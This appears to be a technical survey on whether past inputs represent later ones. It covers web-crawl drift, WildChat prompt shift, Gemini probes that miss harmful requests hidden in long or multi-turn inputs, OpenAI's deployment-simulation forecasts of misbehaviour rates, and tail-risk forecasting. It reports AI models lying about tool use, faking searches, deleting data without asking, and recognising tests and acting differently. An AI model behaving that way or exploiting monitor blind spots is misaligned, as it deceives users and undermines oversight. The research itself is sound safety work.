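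A topic that disappeared at the same rate would reverse those figures, but old topics rarely disappear from the web, since pages stay online and people keep writing about the past. A later crawl therefore contains much of what an earlier one did, as well as material about events that happened in between. The expansion of Common Crawl in 2017 would have a similar effect, because it added kinds of sites that earlier years lacked, so some of the measured asymmetry may come from the crawler.

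If nearby years represent each other best, recent text should make better training data. Thomas and colleagues compared models trained on the last five years of FineWeb with models trained on every year so far. The models trained on recent text usually predicted the next year's FineWeb documents and medical abstracts better, but there was no clear difference for scientific preprints.

They also measured how fast a test result goes out of date when the model doesn't change. Across 19 models and 12 sets of dated questions, each year's score differed from the previous year's by 2.0 points out of 100 on average, and from the average of all earlier years by 3.1. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that they grouped by month, each month's score differed from the previous month's by 8.5 points and from the average of all earlier months by 15.5. The coverage of a unit's description is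 also a fixed model's score on text from some period, so a figure from recent text is probably a better guide than one from a corpus that spans many years, though how much better will depend on the subject, as it did here.

### Prompts from later months and other users

Web pages differ from what people type into a chatbot. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) ran a similar comparison on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They kept the first prompt and reply from each of 479,000 English conversations and divided these by date into 12 equal parts, which they call months. They also divided them into eight user groups, based on when people first appeared in the data and how often they wrote, and separately into nine places, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

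They fine-tuned three base models, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, on samples of 10,000 prompts and replies (5,000 for places). In each of 192 settings, two models answered the same 100 prompts, one trained on data that matched those prompts and one trained on data that didn't, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. For example, one setting compared a model trained on prompts from Tokyo with one trained on prompts from California, using other prompts from California as the test.

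The main measure of shift was MAUVE, which groups similar prompts into clusters and compares how often each cluster occurs in two samples. The score is near 1 when the samples are nearly alike and near 0 when they hardly overlap. The last three columns compare the mismatched model's performance with the matched model's, averaged over the three base models.

| What differed | MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
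|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random samples) | 0.96 | | | |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Averaged over the three kinds of shift, mismatched models lost 73% of comparisons. This figure measures how often they lost, not by how much. With a shift in time, the mismatched model lost 54% of the comparisons that weren't ties, a modest disadvantage given that two equally good models would each lose half. The disadvantage and the measured shift both grew with the delay. One Qwen model trained on months 0 to 3 lost 53% of all comparisons in month 7 and won about 30%.

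Changes of user group and place hurt performance far more than changes over time, but MAUVE scores didn't predict this. User groups differed less than months did, yet models trained on one group and tested on another lost twice as often as models tested on a different month. Prompts from Tokyo and California had a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average for changes over time, but the Tokyo model lost 77% of its comparisons on Californian prompts. How different two sets of prompts look is therefore a poor guide to how much performance will suffer, at least when comparing different kinds of shift.

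The comparison over time was also a milder test by design, because its matched model trained on all months up to and including the test month, not on the test month alone. If the test month was 5 and the mismatched model trained on months 0 to 2, about half of the matched model's data came from those same three months and only a sixth from month 5. In the other comparisons, the two models' data came from entirely separate groups or places. The table therefore can't show that time matters less than who is writing.

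Mismatched models lost almost every comparison, which is surprising because the models share a base model and trained on the same amount of English text. Better overall data for one group can't explain this, because Seegmiller and Preum tested every pair of groups in both directions. A model with better data would have won on other groups' prompts too.

Repetition may be part of the explanation. Seegmiller and Preum removed duplicate prompts but not prompts that follow one template with a few words changed, and they found several of these from heavy users when they read prompts manually. They kept the test prompts out of the training data, but the same person could still contribute to both sets. The matched model may therefore have been trained on near-copies of the test prompts. Keeping all of each person's prompts in either the training set or the test set would show how much this matters.

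The comparison over time has a different weakness, because the replies changed along with the prompts. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) report in *WildChat* that they suspended their GPT-4 service from July to October 2023, and that from January 2024 it handled more conversations than GPT-3.5 did. The matched model was always trained on the later data, so it may have learned from better replies. Having one model answer all the prompts again would separate the effect of the prompts from that of the replies.

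### Longer inputs and conversations with several turns

Inputs can also change in format while their subject stays the same. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained small classifiers to flag requests for help with cyberattacks by reading the internal activity of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest of these works much like a direction in the model's internal space. It computes an activation at every token and averages over the whole input:

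score = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ) / n

Here xⱼ is the model's internal activity at token j, w is a learned direction and n is the number of tokens. An attention classifier instead takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the activity at each token. A third design computes this kind of average over every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest.

Most of the harmful requests in the training data were under 10,000 tokens long. For the long tests, Kramár and colleagues combined short requests with whole code repositories, and the harmless long inputs averaged over 900,000 tokens. They also tested conversations that became harmful over several turns. The table shows the share of harmful inputs that each classifier missed.

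| Classifier | Short inputs | Long inputs | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 14% | 99% | 63% |
| Attention | 10% | 88% | 36% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9% | 1% | 29% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 9% | 3% | 26% |

High-scoring tokens have less effect on the average score when the input is longer. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 10 each and every other token scores −1. With 900 other tokens, the average is 0.1, which is above a threshold of zero. With 900,000 other tokens, the average is almost exactly −1.

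Training on long inputs nearly eliminated the attention classifier's misses, so Gemini's internal activity contained the necessary information. But it also made training 22 times as expensive. The ten-token classifier trained only on the shorter data and still missed just 3% of the long inputs. The same training data was adequate for one classifier and nearly useless for another, so whether short inputs represent long ones depends on the classifier.

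Part of the attention classifier's 88% may come from its threshold, which Kramár and colleagues set using short inputs. The classifier raised no false alarms on long harmless inputs, so with a lower threshold it might have caught some of the requests it missed.

Classifiers that use the highest score have the opposite problem, because a longer input has more chances to produce a high score by accident. One that used the highest-scoring single tokens raised false alarms on 0.3% of short harmless inputs and 7.8% of long ones. For the ten-token classifier, the rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.2%.

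Length matters for top examples in the same way. Neuronpedia's passages for Gemma 2 have 128 tokens, so an input of 900,000 tokens is as long as about 7,000 of them. If activations were independent, a unit active in one passage in 7,000 would be active somewhere in most inputs of that length. A researcher who judged from short passages that the unit is rarely active would underestimate how often long inputs activate it.

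The results for conversations with several turns are harder to interpret. The training data contained only 41 harmful ones, and Kramár and colleagues did not train a classifier on a large number of them, so there is no properly matched model for comparison. These conversations may also be harder to judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the text directly, missed 9% of short harmful requests and 14% of harmful conversations with several turns. The classifiers' miss rate rose much more, which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain their errors.

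### How researchers collected the later data

A large gap between mismatched and matched models is good evidence that the training data did not represent the test inputs for that model and task, but a small gap is weaker evidence that it did, as the classifiers for long inputs show. Neither result directly tests the description of a unit, which can become wrong without any change in the model's average error. To test descriptions with the same design, a researcher could write one from earlier conversations and another from later ones, then compare how well they predict the unit's activations on other later conversations.

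Such a test would still depend on where the later conversations came from. Zhao and colleagues collected WildChat by offering free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to people who agreed to have their conversations published. The researchers warn that people in computing are probably overrepresented, as are members of the Reddit forums where the link circulated. They also suspect that letting people chat anonymously, without an account, attracted toxic conversations. At least one of two automatic detectors flagged 10% of users' messages as toxic. Seegmiller and Preum used a version without the toxic conversations, so their data left out part of what even this service received.

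If the collection method stays the same, a comparison can still measure change among the people the method reaches. If the method changes, that alone can create drift. Suppose coding questions are always 20% of what people ask chatbots, but a link on a programming forum doubles the chance that someone with a coding question finds the service. The share of coding questions in the collection then rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or 33%, although demand has not changed. Common Crawl's expansion in 2017 is a real example.

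*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a later, larger release of WildChat with random samples of users and conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat's users most resembled the most active Copilot users. Even among people active on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of use in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6% in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot.

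Software seems to have sent many of the prompts in the larger release, since 39% of its conversations share their first 500 characters with at least 99 others. One repeated template, which asks for prompts for the image generator Midjourney, accounts for 4.6% of the release. Seegmiller and Preum use a prompt from this template as an example of how prompts became more elaborate over time. But they chose later prompts because they were unlike the earlier ones, so the example shows that the template appeared, not that users in general had changed how they write.

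Research-like requests for information rose from 13% to 19% of Copilot conversations between April and September 2024, but fell from 23% to 11% of WildChat conversations over a longer period that began in 2023. A forecast of Copilot's share of these requests based on WildChat's trend would have wrongly predicted a fall.

In Copilot, most of the change came from new users with different habits, and existing users changed much less. This is compatible with the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, in which people quickly adapted their prompts to an image generator, because those people were making repeated attempts at a single task. Hicke and Tomlinson followed people's ordinary use over months. Their result suggests that past conversations can represent the later requests of the same users fairly well but misrepresent those of people who join afterwards. A comparison that divides conversations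 only by date combines the two groups, so its result depends partly on how fast the service was growing.

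## Forecasts from recorded conversations, checked after release

A developer can test whether past inputs represent future ones by making a forecast from the past inputs and checking it after release. OpenAI has done this with ChatGPT. Before releasing a model, its researchers take conversations people had with the previous model, have the new one write the next reply, and count how often the replies break OpenAI's rules or mislead the user. After the release, they count again in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how well the two counts agreed for the GPT-5 series.

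This work tests only whether earlier users' inputs represent later ones. It uses no units, activations or top examples. The researchers chose conversations at random, so even a perfect forecast would not show whether the highest-scoring passages represent the rest.

### How the forecast works

The method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages uniformly at random from recent traffic. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete everything after it.
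2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment meant to match the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. A grading model labels each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of flagged replies is the forecast, which the researchers freeze along with the grading instructions.
5. After the release, the same grader labels a random sample of the new model's real replies.

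Let r(X → Y) be the share of flagged replies when model X continues conversations recorded with model Y, and r(X) the share in X's real use. GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2, so r(5.4 → 5.2) is the forecast of r(5.4). Each prefix contains GPT-5.2's replies and the user's reactions to them, unless the sampled message opened the conversation. The simulation therefore can't show how people would have adapted to GPT-5.4, as volunteers in a study by Jahani and colleagues adapted to a new image generator. It also covers only one reply per conversation, although simulating several made no meaningful difference in preliminary experiments.

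Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine concern the model's conduct, such as inventing the results of a tool.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing against, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was.

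### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares predicted and actual rates for 60 forecasts, covering 20 categories for each of three releases. The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was 1.5-fold, equivalent to predicting 15 or 6.7 cases per 100,000 when the actual rate is 10.

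The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In GPT-5.4's real use, the rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. For that release, the correlation calculated from the published rates was about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumed no change since GPT-5.2. The median error was about 1.5-fold for both.

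The two methods made their large errors in different categories. The table shows six of the 20, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 339.0 | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
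| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

For the main registered test, the team scored each forecast by how improbable it made the outcome:

score = −[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate and K is the number of flagged replies among N real ones. Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better than the simplest forecast, which assumes unchanged rates, in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse (p-value 0.66). The average depends heavily on large misses in common categories. The simulation did much better in the category of lying about tools, but it lost more than that gain in fabricated facts and calculator hacking combined. The study therefore provides no evidence that simulation forecasts better overall than assuming unchanged rates.

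Simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real user inputs on which earlier models had misbehaved. Nine categories have a challenging-prompts test, which gives 27 cases over three releases. In 13 of these cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13, and the challenging prompts in 7.

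Part of that gap comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the challenging prompts' six misses. Every model's recorded failure rate on extremism was zero, so the prompts couldn't predict a rise or a fall. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, about what guessing would achieve. Nobody knows before a release which changes will be large, so a user of the method couldn't separate the predictions about large changes from those about smaller ones.

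The challenging prompts are also unrepresentative by design. To convert their results into rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a line to three earlier models' results in each category. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent crime, and the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, close to the simulation's forecast of 12.0. A new model may handle the inputs its predecessor failed on and can still fail on ordinary inputs that nobody thought to collect.

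### Separating changed inputs from a faulty simulation

A wrong forecast doesn't necessarily mean that the old conversations were unrepresentative. The simulated environment may also have differed from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment as well:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

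The left side is the full error. The first bracket measures the shift in inputs, because only the source of the prefixes differs while the model and environment stay the same. The second compares simulated and real replies that follow conversations from the same deployment, so any difference beyond chance comes from the environment. The two errors multiply, so they can cancel. If old prefixes double a rate and the simulation halves it, the forecast will be exactly right.

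The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. The worst error was 21-fold, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. If the change in prefixes contributed at most that much to the 21-fold error, the environment contributed at least a factor of 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference.

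This is the study's best evidence that past inputs can represent later ones. The inputs were GPT-5.2 conversations from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, between six weeks and three and a half months before the GPT-5.4 conversations of 12 to 26 March. However, a 2.5-fold error is not small when about half of the rates changed by less than 1.5-fold between the two models. Some of the error may be due to chance. If the simulation used about 200,000 prefixes, its forecast of 1.3 cases of extremism per 100,000 came from only two or three flagged replies.

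More recent prefixes might reduce the error. In the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions during those weeks, so users' inputs don't explain all of the variation. Williams and colleagues still concluded that they should probably have sampled only the latest traffic instead of the whole period, which agrees with Thomas and colleagues' results on web text.

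For someone checking a unit's description, the shift in prefixes matters more than the environment. The unit's activation on a user's message doesn't depend on the reply, so no simulation is needed. But the 2.5-fold figure doesn't measure loss of coverage, because a description can fail on inputs that never lead to misbehaviour.

### Conversations that depend on tools

The environment is hardest to reproduce when a model works as an agent, reading files, running commands and calling online services. Those files and services may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the forecast is meant to predict.

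Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. To measure realism, they showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. At first, the judge picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost chance level, when the simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of online services.

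That figure may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers had adjusted the instructions for the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report published with the model, the simulated sessions won 42% of comparisons against a newer judge.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has kept using the method but has found the forecasts hard to check. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) included forecasts from GPT-5.4 conversations and warned that they were sometimes significantly biased. By the release of GPT-5.6 in July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison with GPT-5.5's real rates infeasible.

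For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, OpenAI compared two simulations on the same prefixes, r(5.6 → 5.5) and r(5.5 → 5.5). Their ratio is still correct if the simulated environment halves both rates, but not if the environment affects the two models differently. That could easily happen with a fault like calculator hacking, which depends on how a particular model uses a tool. The environment had improved, at least for disallowed content. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned conduct.

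OpenAI partly checked one later forecast. Compared with GPT-5.5 in simulated coding sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol took more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of the model.

### A public substitute for private traffic

People outside OpenAI can't sample ChatGPT's traffic. Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, whose conversations were by then two to three years old, could take its place. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the results with the models' real rates. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat replies also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared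 with 50% for guessing.

An average error of 2.44-fold is better than one might expect, given how badly WildChat represents the mix of topics in Copilot. A fault can occur at similar rates in two datasets with different mixes of topics, as long as it is about equally common in each topic. For example, if a model conceals uncertainty about as often in recipes as in essays, its overall rate will be similar in any collection of the two.

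In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) analyse more models than Williams and colleagues do, so the two teams' figures differ. The last two rows of the table give the average error for misaligned conduct. The grader normally reads the model's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see, so both teams also tested the grader without that reasoning.

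| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, GPT-5 and o3 |
| Grader sees the reasoning | 2.5-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Grader doesn't see it | 3.1-fold | 4.0-fold |

In the larger analysis, the correlation between WildChat's rates and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within about 11-fold of the real rates. For a fault that occurs 20 times per 100,000 replies, that range is about 2 to 220. WildChat can therefore help separate common faults from rare ones, but it gives only a rough estimate of any particular rate.

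For the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that isn't done, they report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That can't be the same kind of average as the table's 3.6-fold error, which covers these six categories and only two others. A few extreme misses may account for much of the 37-fold difference. But it makes sense that errors were larger in these categories, because short conversations give a model few opportunities to misreport a long task. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

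Rankings of models may depend less on the choice of inputs. Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios to provoke misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order, even though their inputs have little in common. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may mostly measure ordinary faults such as invented facts. If so, the agreement is weak evidence about rare, serious failures, and neither ranking predicts how often a model will misbehave in use.

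### Tests that a model can recognise

Hand-written tests can be unrepresentative even when their subject matter is realistic, because a model may detect that they are tests. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of the inputs it takes to be tests and 4% of all others, and that it mistakes 5% of real inputs for tests. Its rate of misbehaviour in use is then 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 4% = 3.85%. If it recognises every prompt in a test set as a test, the measured rate will be 1%, however large the set is. Reweighting the prompts can't correct this, because the set has no unrecognised prompts to weight more heavily.

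The error can go in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognized when it was being tested. They showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test or real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for any thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

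| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to score well) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (programming tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
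| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The first column is in effect a classifier two-sample test, like the one Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe. With equal numbers of tests and real conversations, the model would classify about 97% of them correctly, so the two kinds of input differ. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

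When asked, GPT-5.2 identified nearly every AIME problem as a test, but its reasoning rarely mentioned grading while it solved one. Awareness also varied between tests of the same kind. The 26.8% figure for scheming comes mostly from one test, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples. In 8 of the 15 scheming tests, the reasoning never mentioned an alignment test.

However, a model's silence about being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests more often than Claude Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%), but mentioned them spontaneously less often (2.3% against 11.0%). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, compares how often that developer's model mentions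 being tested in safety tests and in real use, and gives the same warning.

Recorded conversations avoid most of these signs because real people wrote the prompts, but the advantage may shrink as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks by the company's staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models produced the original sessions, so some of the difference may come from Astra itself and not from flaws in the simulation.

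The main finding held up when OpenAI set these cases aside. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol across all tasks, and about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model mentioned a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found test awareness much more often in its own hand-written scenarios, in 41% to 51% of Astra's samples. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in these scenarios were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

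### Limits of recorded conversations

The forecasts for ChatGPT cover only part of its traffic. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, everyone who doesn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and developers who use the models through OpenAI's API. They applied the same filters when they checked the forecasts, so a good match doesn't show that the forecasts hold for the people and uses they excluded.

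The check can also miss grading errors, because the same grader produced both the forecasts and the outcomes. GPT-5.4's measured rate of unsafe mental-health replies was 5.2 per 100,000. A grader that wrongly flags one reply in 20,000 would account for 5 of those 5.2. It would make the same mistakes before and after the release, so the forecast would look accurate even if the real rate were close to zero.

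Old conversations also can't contain uses that don't exist yet, such as those a new tool makes possible. The four GPT-5 releases were similar products a few months apart, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence that the forecasts would hold up if what a model can do suddenly expanded.

The audit for unknown faults also has a limited record. It would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, but that was fairly common and the only new kind of misalignment the team knew of in the period. For GPT-5.4, the audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. The team had calculated in advance that such a result would rule out new faults in more than about 0.003% of replies. This threshold is higher than the 3/n rule gives, because the team assumed that the audit would reliably detect a fault only after ten occurrences and allowed for up to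 ten different new faults.

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, but much rarer failures can still matter in a service with hundreds of millions of users. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations where failures are more likely and correcting for this afterwards, though that won't help if old conversations never trigger the failure.

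## Forecasting rare behaviour from the highest scores in a sample

Rerunning recorded conversations can't measure a failure that happens once in a hundred million messages. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the risk of such failures from queries that haven't caused any. They score each query in a sample by how likely it is to produce the behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten highest scores to a much larger number of queries. The forecast therefore needs both the highest scores and a sample that represents deployment.

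### A score for queries that haven't failed

A chat model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same query can get 9,999 harmless replies and then a harmful one. Jones and colleagues use the term "elicitation probability" for p, the probability that a reply to the query shows the behaviour. One reply gives only a yes or a no, whereas p separates a query that fails once in 10,000 replies from one that fails once in a billion, even when neither fails during the test. They turn p into a score using natural logarithms:

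ψ = −log(−log p)

A probability p of one in a million gives a score ψ of −2.63, one in 10,000 gives −2.22, and 50% gives 0.37. Any score converts back to a probability through p = exp(−exp(−ψ)), so extrapolating the score can't produce a probability above 1.

### How the largest score grows with the number of queries

Let S(ψ) be the share of all queries that score above ψ. If n queries are independent draws from one distribution, the chance that none of them scores above ψ is

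(1 − S(ψ))ⁿ ≈ exp(−n · S(ψ))

This chance is close to 1 when S(ψ) is far below 1/n and close to 0 when S(ψ) is far above it. The largest of n scores therefore tends to lie near the score that one query in n exceeds.

A sample of 1,000 queries doesn't show which score one query in 100,000 exceeds, so the forecast needs an assumption about the shape of S. Hydrologists have the same problem when they estimate the size of a 100-year flood from a few decades of records. They use extreme value theory, whose central theorem says that the largest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, can approach only three families of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel family, and treat the logarithm of S as a straight line at high scores:

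log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative

Setting S(ψ) to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the forecast:

ψ(n) ≈ −(log n + b) / a

Each tenfold increase in n then raises the largest score by the same amount. Jones and colleagues compare the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold the deeper water is.

The reason given for expecting a Gumbel distribution is an analogy with training. As developers train a model with more computation, the logarithm of its prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation. Looking for the worst query in a larger sample is also a kind of search, so it might follow a similar pattern. The analogy is loose, and the case for the method depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts are.

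### From 1,000 queries to 100,000

Suppose a researcher scores 1,000 queries and keeps the ten highest scores. About one query in 1,001 should score at least as high as the first of these, two in 1,001 as high as the second, and so on down to ten in 1,001. That gives ten pairs of ψ and log S, and least squares finds the line that fits them best. With invented scores, let the result be a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so

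ψ(100,000) = −(11.51 − 19.52) / (−5.68) = −1.41

which corresponds to a p of 1.7%. The same line gives the other rows of this table, and the last two lie beyond the sample.

| One query in ... scores at least this high | ψ | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

Even if the line is exactly right, the largest p among 100,000 queries depends on which queries happen to arrive. It would lie between about 0.7% and 9% in nine samples out of ten.

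The line also gives the combined risk from all the queries. If the model replies once to each query, the chance that at least one reply shows the behaviour is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)… If all the queries follow the line, this chance is roughly 10% for 100,000 queries and roughly 0.1% for 1,000, so a researcher who collected one reply to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly not see the behaviour.

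### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, mostly with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. A language model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 subjects. The researchers fitted the line to samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the largest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the sample, which assumes that −log p is log-normal. Ordinary queries largely determine that fit, because they far outnumber the extreme ones.

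The forecast of the largest p was within a factor of ten of the real value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The next table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, where 1 means a factor of ten.

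| Forecast | Queries in the sample | Queries in deployment | Top ten scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest p, misuse | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of misuse queries with p above a threshold | 100 to 1,000 | up to 100,000 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Largest p, misaligned choices | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

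An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is about 50-fold, so some forecasts in the first row must have been wrong by at least that much. If the 72% covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The last row comes from multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's weights elsewhere. The researchers varied the instructions that set the model's role, such as sales or medical assistant, and measured the probability that the model chose the misaligned answer. The errors in this row look small partly because two-option questions seldom produce the very low probabilities that make large errors possible. When no instruction in the sample raised the probability of the misaligned answer above 50%, the errors were 0.19 for the top ten and 0.28 for the baseline.

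For most of the misuse tests, p was the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, which a computer can calculate without generating any replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) describe this as a handcrafted proxy for the probability of any harmful reply. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test with real replies. They collected at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries per subject and counted those that contained a telling keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of 3 for assuming that the largest p in the sample would not grow. This test provides better evidence than the fixed sentences do, although its forecasts reached only 10,000 queries.

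They also used the forecasts to plan a search for failures. With a fixed budget, a tester could have a cheap model write many queries or an expensive one write fewer, better ones. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

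### Why ten scores give an uncertain line

Ten points determine the line, so another sample of the same size can give a quite different forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, calculated the size of the resulting error when the true relationship is exactly straight. Their figures imply that, with 44 queries in the sample and 891 in deployment, the typical error is as large as the one caused by getting the number of deployment queries wrong by a factor of 25.

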